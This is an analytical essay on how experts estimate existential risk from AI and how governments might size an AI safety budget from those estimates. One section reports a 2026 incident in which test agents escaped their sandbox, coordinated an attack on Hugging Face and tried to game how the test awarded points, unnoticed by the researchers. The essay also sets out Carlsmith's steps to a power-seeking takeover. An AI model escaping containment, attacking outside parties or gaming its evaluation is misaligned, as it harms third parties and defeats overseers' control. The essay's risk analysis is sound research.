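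Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Among 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety who answered a survey in February 2026, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the 2023 question to an audience at Harvard, and the median answer before the event was around 50%. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field or attend a talk about its dangers, and people who think the danger is small may never study it, so these answers cannot be treated as a sample of informed opinion.

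A separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, since someone can believe there is a 10% risk of disaster and still worry more about something else. But it shows how much more prominent the risk becomes when a survey asks about it directly.

Asking AI models to estimate the risk adds little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey question. Their usual answer of 10% probably repeats polls and commentary in their training data.

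### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels try to improve on surveys by asking more precise questions and requiring people to explain their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the median answers from AI experts.

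| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of progress changes the risk by a factor of five for the century and about twelve for the next few years. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous each scenario would be and still give very different overall estimates, because they disagree about which scenario is likely. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

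Some of the panel members were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute in 2022, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed after months of trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the median probability given for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to be visible on its chart.

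One could reasonably trust either the AI experts or the superforecasters. AI experts know more about the technology, but they chose a field they consider important, which may incline them to expect dramatic results. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, since trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research. But that research mostly covered events that resemble earlier ones, and superforecasters could be wrong about AI because they rely on how often similar things have happened before.

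A follow-up study brought together a "concerned" group and a "sceptical" group. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Lohn, 2026), reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Their estimates were much closer for the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would drastically reduce the population or people's wellbeing, or cause extinction. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come, which matters a great deal when setting a budget for the next few years.

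The 2026 panel also agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such events have closer precedents, and these forecasts can be checked by 2050, whereas a forecast for 2100 can't be checked until long after the money is spent.

### Building the estimate from steps

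Another method is to break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this for the period to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show what happens if every estimate except the final one is ten percentage points lower or higher.

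| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, acts strategically and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of these systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% | 55% | 75% |
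| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All steps together** | **5%** | **1.8%** | **12%** |

Reasonable people could easily disagree by ten points on any of these steps, and that is enough to change the result nearly sevenfold. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The method lets a critic say which step is wrong, but the list of steps may be wrong too. A catastrophe could happen in a way the list leaves out, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. A long list can also make the estimate too low if people forget to adjust each step's probability for the steps before it. If the first four steps have happened, efforts to control AI have gone badly, so the fifth should look more likely than it does today. On the other hand, a vivid story about losing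 control feels more likely than it is, and writing out the steps shows how many things have to go wrong.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to using a single number for each step of the calculation when people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Using the whole range of estimates instead, Bates got a best estimate of 1.6% and a better than even chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. An average can hide two very different situations. If nine out of ten possible worlds have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 41% risk, the average is 5%, although no world has a 5% risk.

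Bates reached the lower figure partly by using a geometric mean, and commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* argued over whether that was right. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. A geometric mean can be a good way to combine several people's views of one quantity, but the ordinary average is usually better for a budget that depends on expected deaths. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, expected deaths are those of a 5% risk, about five times what the geometric mean implies.

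### Incidents that fall short of catastrophe

Meltdowns are rare, so engineers who study nuclear plants learn from near misses. They estimate how often a certain kind of failure occurs and multiply that rate by the chance that it would lead to a meltdown. In AI, an obvious candidate for this kind of study occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

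METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main purpose was to learn how the test awarded points and get around it. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know the attack was happening. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

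In the breach, large numbers of AI agents cooperated on an attack against a real company without anyone asking them to, and a leading company failed to notice. Before July, someone could reasonably have doubted that either would happen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems in late 2025 lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but the breach suggests that this judgement is a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

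The evidence about catastrophe is much weaker. The agents were trying to beat a test, and nothing in these findings suggests that they aimed to harm people or could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down. The engineers' method requires both the number of such breaches and the chance that one grows into a catastrophe. Breaches are becoming easier to count, but that chance is still a guess. With four breaches a year, the annual risk is 0.4% if one in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, and 0.0004% if one in a million would.

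A person can still use the incident to revise an earlier estimate. Suppose she had put the risk this century at 5%, and thinks a breach like this was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of about 14%. If she thinks the breach was only 1.2 times as likely, her estimate rises to about 6%. An incident can also make the future safer by frightening people into taking precautions. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead governments to step in before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

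The panel finished before the breach, so its figures don't reflect it. In early October, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the chance of catastrophe this century, and more than four in ten put it at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That share is no higher than in the AI Impacts survey of 2024. The samples and questions differ too much to prove that researchers' views didn't change, but there is no sign of a large shift.

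### When the argument itself may be wrong

People who think the risk is tiny usually have an argument for it, and the argument could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

- P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%.

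- Argument sound: 0.000001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.000001
- Argument flawed: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- Total ≈ 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The risk is about a hundred times higher than the argument's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

Assuming a 1% chance that an argument is flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations. If the chances that these are good enough are 99.9%, 99.5% and 99.6%, the chance that all three are good enough is 99%. They also cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

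Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might produce a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning behind that figure was wrong, and a one-in-a-million risk of disaster if it was, the total risk would be about 10^-12, which is still very small but vastly larger than 10^-40.

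Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for unknown flaws in an argument mostly raises a risk estimate that is near zero, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. They make this point in reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of doom but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the overall estimate should be about 80%. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses can reduce the effect of possible flaws. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, would lower the estimate in the one-in-a-million example from 1 in 10,000 to about two in a million.

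The formula is most useful against claims that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible. It is less useful for estimates around 10%, because most arguments about AI are far less secure than those in particle physics. If an argument has an even chance of being wrong, the result depends mostly on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is wrong, which no calculation can provide.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

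Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. They start from the idea that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download, with reasons that people could not reasonably reject. In their view, a probability with no sound method behind it is not such a reason, even when it comes from an eminent person.

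This premise is more convincing for bans than for budgets. A research grant doesn't stop anyone from building anything, and governments spend taxes on many things whose benefits are disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, which would include the foundations that provide much of the field's money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large set of trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

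The next premise is that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. No past case is similar enough to AI. Researchers have compared AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory of AI risk like the physics that astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids.

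Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree, since no event is exactly like any other. A defender of forecasting can therefore use partly similar cases to estimate parts of the risk. For example, the history of industrial accidents is evidence of how often companies ignore warnings, though not of the chance of extinction. A model like Carlsmith's can combine such estimates. A critic can reply that the parts with good evidence matter least, and that the combined figure is only as reliable as its weakest estimate.

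That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude, their track records cannot show who is right about rare disasters. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But on ordinary questions their scores would be so similar that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

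Narayanan and Kapoor's mathematics is right, but it applies best to disputes about very small risks. In their approximation, the number of forecasts needed to detect a bad forecaster is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster gives. If that probability is 10%, roughly ten thousand forecasts are enough, which a large group could make. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an August 2024 reply, that numerical forecasts of AI progress also make people accountable, because others can see who keeps getting it right. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worthwhile. They deny that skill at predicting a model's test scores carries over to predicting extinction, and nobody has evidence that it does.

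Their last premise is that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the safety community a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. On Metaculus, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, which encourages forecasters to stay on the high side when they are unsure. They say there are also reasons people might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out of the essay. Considering only the reasons for overestimation is a fair way to test a proposal to restrict AI but a poor way to choose a budget, because spending too little can also be a serious mistake.

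They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Another reader raised a problem that matters even more for budgets, which is that a forecast of catastrophe usually accounts for what the forecaster expects people to do to prevent it. If an expert gives 3% because she expects governments and companies to spend heavily on safety, her 3% is no reason to spend less. Setting a budget requires estimates of the risk at each level of spending, which the surveys and panels above don't ask for.

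Lohn agrees that a single probability is misleading, and proposes replacing it with three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, the strength of the evidence that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, in which case she is sure about the odds. She might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, in which case she has almost no evidence, and the little she has is split one to three. A government should probably respond to these two cases differently, in particular by spending more on research when the expert is mostly ignorant.

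### Acting on a range

The simplest response to a range of estimates is to act on their average, which depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets. Someone who trusts the concerned and sceptical groups equally gets a risk of about 12.6%, halfway between 25% and 0.1%. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right gets about 2.6%. That is about 26 times the sceptics' figure, so even someone who mostly agrees with the sceptics has to plan for a substantial risk.

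A government could instead look for measures that do some good whatever the risk turns out to be. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to start a pandemic with or without help from AI. But such measures may be far too small if the risk is high. A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests working out the level of risk at which the decision would change. The government would then only need to know whether the risk is above or below that level.

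A third possibility is to pay for better information first. In this hypothetical example, a government has three options and thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high and an 80% chance that it is low. All figures are in billions of dollars, after subtracting the cost.

| Option | Net benefit if the risk is low | Net benefit if the risk is high | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
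| Modest measures | 0.5 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Large programme | −9 | 30 | −1.2 |

The modest measures have the higher expected benefit and do some good in both cases, so the government should choose them. The large programme becomes the better choice only when the chance of high risk passes 32%. But if research could reveal which case is true before the government had to choose, it would run the large programme when the risk was high and the modest measures when it was low. The expected benefit would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 6.4, or $4 billion more than without the research, so the government should pay at most $4 billion for a perfect answer.

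Research is never perfect, but a study that gave the right answer 80% of the time in either case would still be worth about $1.7 billion. A study that could not change the government's choice would be worth nothing. Waiting for results may also reduce the good the large programme does, because it would start later.

Research that would change people's minds is hard to find. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed theirs, even though they could earn money by persuading others. When the concerned and sceptical groups looked for questions that events would soon answer, one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap between them by only about one percentage point out of roughly twenty. Narrower questions, such as whether companies can detect agents that break out of a test, are more promising because an investigation can answer them in weeks and funders can use the answers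 to decide what safety work to fund next.

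## Turning a risk into a budget

A government that has estimated the risk still has to decide how much to pay to reduce it. Charles Jones has worked out the most explicit method, which treats safety spending as a choice between enjoying income now and buying a better chance of living to enjoy it later. His answers for the United States range from nothing to almost 30% of national income, and they depend heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

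### The choice between consumption and safety

Jones imagines a typical American with income y, who spends c on consumption and x on reducing AI risk. At the end of a period of several years, either AI kills everyone or the danger passes for good. She chooses the split that maximises:

- u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is her wellbeing from consumption during the period, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction if she spends x. V is the wellbeing she expects from the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts V because it comes later. Safety spending lowers her wellbeing now and raises the chance that she gets V.

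At the best split, moving one more dollar in either direction would do no good. Economists call this the first-order condition:

- u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If the right side is larger, she should spend more on safety. Rearranging the condition gives a formula for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

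- s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Risk is the probability of extinction that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, divided by a year's consumption. Jones uses the standard $10 million and average consumption of $56,000, which makes about 180. For effectiveness and risk he picks what he considers low figures, 0.01 and 1%:

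- 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. This assumption may be less pessimistic than it sounds, because 1.8% of US GDP is already more than $500 billion a year, and nobody knows what a second $500 billion would achieve. If the risk is 5%, the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same formula gives a budget of about 8% of GDP.

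### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The short formula treats effectiveness as a fixed number. In the full model each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and some of the risk stays however much people spend. If G is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP, the model amounts to:

- remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

The table defines the symbols and gives Jones's values.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
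|---|---|---|
| δ₀: risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ: share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ: share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| T: years until the danger has passed | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and that a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and he gives no weight to people not yet born. He then changes one assumption at a time.

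| Case | Best safety budget, % of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 |
| Danger passes in 5 years | 16.9 |
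| Danger passes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5 |

The baseline budget is nearly nine times the 1.8% from the short formula, mainly because effectiveness at that point on the curve is 0.275 instead of 0.01. Better results per dollar don't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than the baseline because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

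Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, which leaves fewer than 2% of runs in between. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a zero budget fell to 12.8%.

The 8.1% is an average of the best budgets across runs, and each run assumes the government knows exactly how large the risk is and how well money works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so 8.1% isn't necessarily the best choice. If it thinks the right answer is equally likely to be 16% or nothing, spending 8% could be the best compromise, but that depends on how bad it would be to spend too much or too little, which the average doesn't take into account.

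### When the best budget is zero

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it protects. Putting x = 0 into the first-order condition and simplifying, Jones finds that this happens when:

- ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is here the most a person would give, in years of income, to eliminate all the risk that money can remove. Jones starts with a 40-year-old who has 40 years to live and values them at $10 million. After ten years she has 30 years left, worth $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Money can remove half of the 1% risk, so her WTP is 120 × 0.5% = 0.6 years of income. The test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

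Fairly small changes in the assumptions bring the test result below 1. With the sceptical forecasters' risk estimate of 0.1%, the result is 0.3. If money can remove only a tenth of the risk, or if spending a year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable part, the result is 0.6. In each of these cases, the best budget drops from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

The best budget can be zero only because, on the curve Jones chose, the first dollar removes a limited amount of risk and may not pay for itself. If effectiveness were always 0.01, as in the short formula, the first dollars would be enormously productive and the best budget would never reach zero. At a risk of 0.1%, it would be 0.18% of GDP. A curve could also start almost flat, if a field needs trained people and laboratories before it produces anything, and then only a large budget would be worthwhile. No data exist to choose between these curves,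 and the simulations treat every value of ξ from 0 to 99% as equally likely.

None of these curves includes the possibility that safety spending increases risk. A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (3 OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000) asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

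### A mismatch of units

The baseline result also fails a simple check, because the recommended budget costs about four times what the risk reduction is worth. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, Jones values removing the entire 1% at $100,000 per person, so removing a third of it is worth about $33,000.

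The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of income as one unit when he works out how much risk the spending removes, but one year of consumption as one unit when he values a life. The remaining life is therefore worth 120 units instead of 12, which makes the benefit of safety spending look ten times larger than it is. With consistent units, the test for a zero budget gives 0.3 in the baseline, and the best budget is zero.

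Large budgets may still be right. The risk and the value of life affect the result only through their product, so a tenfold error in one has the same effect as a tenfold error in the other. The right budget in the model is 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%, so people who accept the surveys of AI researchers would still get very large budgets. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, spending would be justified only if safety work were more effective than Jones assumes.

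The short formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8% is right if the spending lasts one year, but spread over ten years it becomes about 0.18% a year, or $54 billion. The simulations have the same problem. With consistent units, the best budget would be zero in most of them, because they include no risk above 2%. Jones used the original figures again in a presentation in August 2025. His introductory estimate avoids the error because it spreads the $100,000 over two decades, which gives about 5% of GDP a year. But that is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, and it doesn't account for whether spending can remove it.

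### The gap between the model and actual spending

In the same presentation, Jones equated a third of 1% of US GDP with $100 billion, so 1% is about $300 billion a year. The whole world spends between $1.1 billion and $4.4 billion on AI safety. If the right amount is 1% of US GDP, with nothing added by other countries, spending should be roughly 70 to 270 times what it is now.

Current spending is at most 0.015% of US GDP. In almost all of Jones's simulations, the best budget is either zero or at least 65 times that. This is partly because the curve assumes a single kind of spending that starts to lose effectiveness immediately. In practice, a government could have a few excellent projects costing a billion dollars and no others worth funding, in which case a budget close to the present one would be right.

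Jones concluded in the presentation that spending $100 billion a year is easy to justify. At $10 million a life, that sum has to prevent 10,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans to be worthwhile, so each year's spending has to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 34,000. On his baseline curve, the spending lowers the risk by only about 1 in 87,000. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%, the spending would lower it by 1 in 17,000, about twice the reduction required.

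A separate problem is whether anyone could spend $100 billion well. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023; the slides carry that date but discuss the 2025 paper) notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans goes further, claiming that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

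Gans overstates his case that the main loss from pursuing safety is having to wait longer for growth and medical advances, a loss that a research budget would reflect little of. Work on detecting dangerous behaviour in models, or on making it harder to build a biological weapon, can go ahead at any pace of development, though nobody can say how much of the risk it removes.

### A budget built from a list of measures

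Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start with a list of measures the US government could fund to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The list includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect all of it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

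They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, which gives the following calculation for Americans:

- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points off each person's risk of death
- 0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected deaths prevented
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- discounted at 7% a year for ten years ≈ $646 billion

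The benefits exceed the costs even though Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, a value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world that fit the evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems plausible for the list as a whole, but it is a judgement. It is far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points. Two calculations that value lives in much the same way can therefore differ by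 a factor of twenty in how much a dollar reduces risk.

We can also learn little about AI on its own from this calculation, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest is for pandemics. On their figures, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, which is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near what they believe.

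Spending $10 billion over ten years comes to $1 billion a year, about the lowest estimate of what the world already spends. That would be a large increase for the US government, whose AI institute started with up to $10 million, but 1% of GDP is 300 times as much. Someone can therefore believe that governments spend much too little on AI safety without accepting figures close to Jones's.

### Paying to remove the danger entirely

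In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year for complete safety. This assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction when AI takes over the economy and a further 1% chance 50 years later. The figure is about 25% if AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%. It is 87.5% if the chance of immediate extinction is 10%. All three figures are upper limits on a sensible budget.

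Growiec and Prettner also calculate that the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in return for faster growth. Their text gives this figure as 0.0028% in one place, but that is an error, because the table behind it lists the probability as 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

That 0.28% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, θ. At θ = 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. Above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. With the same growth and discount rates, the largest acceptable risk is 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most studies of how people behave.

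The result also depends on the level of consumption at which life has no value, and the paper's numbers for this are odd. They imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If average consumption is around $47,000 a year, a life on slightly more than $1 a year would count as worth living. At θ = 1.5, people would already have more than 99% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so growth could add almost nothing and hardly any risk would be worth taking. If people consumed only 100 times the zero-value level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. The planner's willingness to pay changes much less, from 25% of consumption to 19% in the case above.

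Jones studied a similar choice in an earlier paper, with growth of 10% a year. People for whom θ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because they already risk dying from disease and giving up AI would mean giving up the cures.

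### Whether extinction is the sum of everyone's deaths

Jones applies the value of a statistical life, which comes from small, separate risks, to a case in which everyone dies together. The calculation treats a 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die as equal to the certain death of 3.4 million, because the expected number of deaths is the same, but few people would consider the two equally bad.

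Judith Chevalier (2025) raises this problem in *Existential AI risk*, her comment on Jones's chapter, published in the same National Bureau of Economic Research volume. She looks at what governments pay to stop asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She puts the chance of an asteroid destroying all or much of the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that NASA's work, including a 2022 test in which a spacecraft changed an asteroid's path, has halved that risk.

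- 2.4 in a million × 10 years × 1/2 = 12 in a million
- 12 in a million × 340 million people ≈ 4,100 expected deaths prevented
- $3 billion ÷ 4,100 ≈ $0.75 million per death

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Putting Chevalier's figure into Jones's model would lower the test value for a zero budget from 3 to 0.3, so Jones's baseline budget would be zero even with his original units.

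This is decent evidence of what governments are willing to pay, but weak evidence of what they should pay. Chevalier points out that the public strongly supports asteroid defence, and suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. In that case asteroid defence is underfunded too. Her figure is also an average over all spending so far, so it is a poor guide to the value of the next dollar.

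Extinction could also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an evolutionary reason. When one person dies, others survive and have children, but a disaster that kills everyone at once leaves nobody to do so. Species should therefore evolve to fear shared risks more than separate ones of the same size. Many people would add that extinction destroys everything past generations built. But Chevalier notes that some philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all, apart from the deaths themselves. A government that uses the ordinary value of life takes a middle position without direct evidence for it.

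Chevalier also worries about free-riding between countries. Other countries could leave the research to the US, or take more risks with AI if the US holds back. This affects whether a budget is politically realistic more than how large it should be. Jones counts only American lives, as do Shulman and Thornley, so by their figures the US would gain even if it paid for the research alone.

### The comparison with Covid

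Jones begins his argument with the Covid pandemic. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues estimated that society would be willing to pay as much as 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people.

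The comparison shows that rich countries will accept large losses to avoid death, but we can't use it to set a budget for AI. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Scaling the 4% from a 0.3% risk to a 1% risk gives a one-off payment of about 13% of a year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years, far below the 15.8% from his model. The 0.3% is also the death rate after people had taken precautions. The benefit of those precautions was the deaths they prevented, which are much harder to estimate.

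People also knew that they could reduce their own chance of catching Covid by staying at home. Lashkari observes that Covid deaths were clearly identifiable and the costs well defined, while the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the investment would be. He suggests climate change as a closer parallel and puts US spending on it at 0.6–1.2% of GDP. That is near Jones's lower figures, though climate scientists have much better evidence about the danger and the remedies.

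### Losses without a limit

Some people think no finite budget can be large enough. The best-known version of this idea comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, whose *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that the expected loss can be infinite if the probability of very bad outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units of wellbeing, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on forever. Each step adds one unit to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit.

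In Weitzman's model, this happens because scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, and because wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that took the result literally would give up almost everything for a little protection. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on special assumptions and that people plainly don't behave this way. Weitzman discussed capping the loss using something like the value of a statistical life, which makes the answer finite but very sensitive to the cap.

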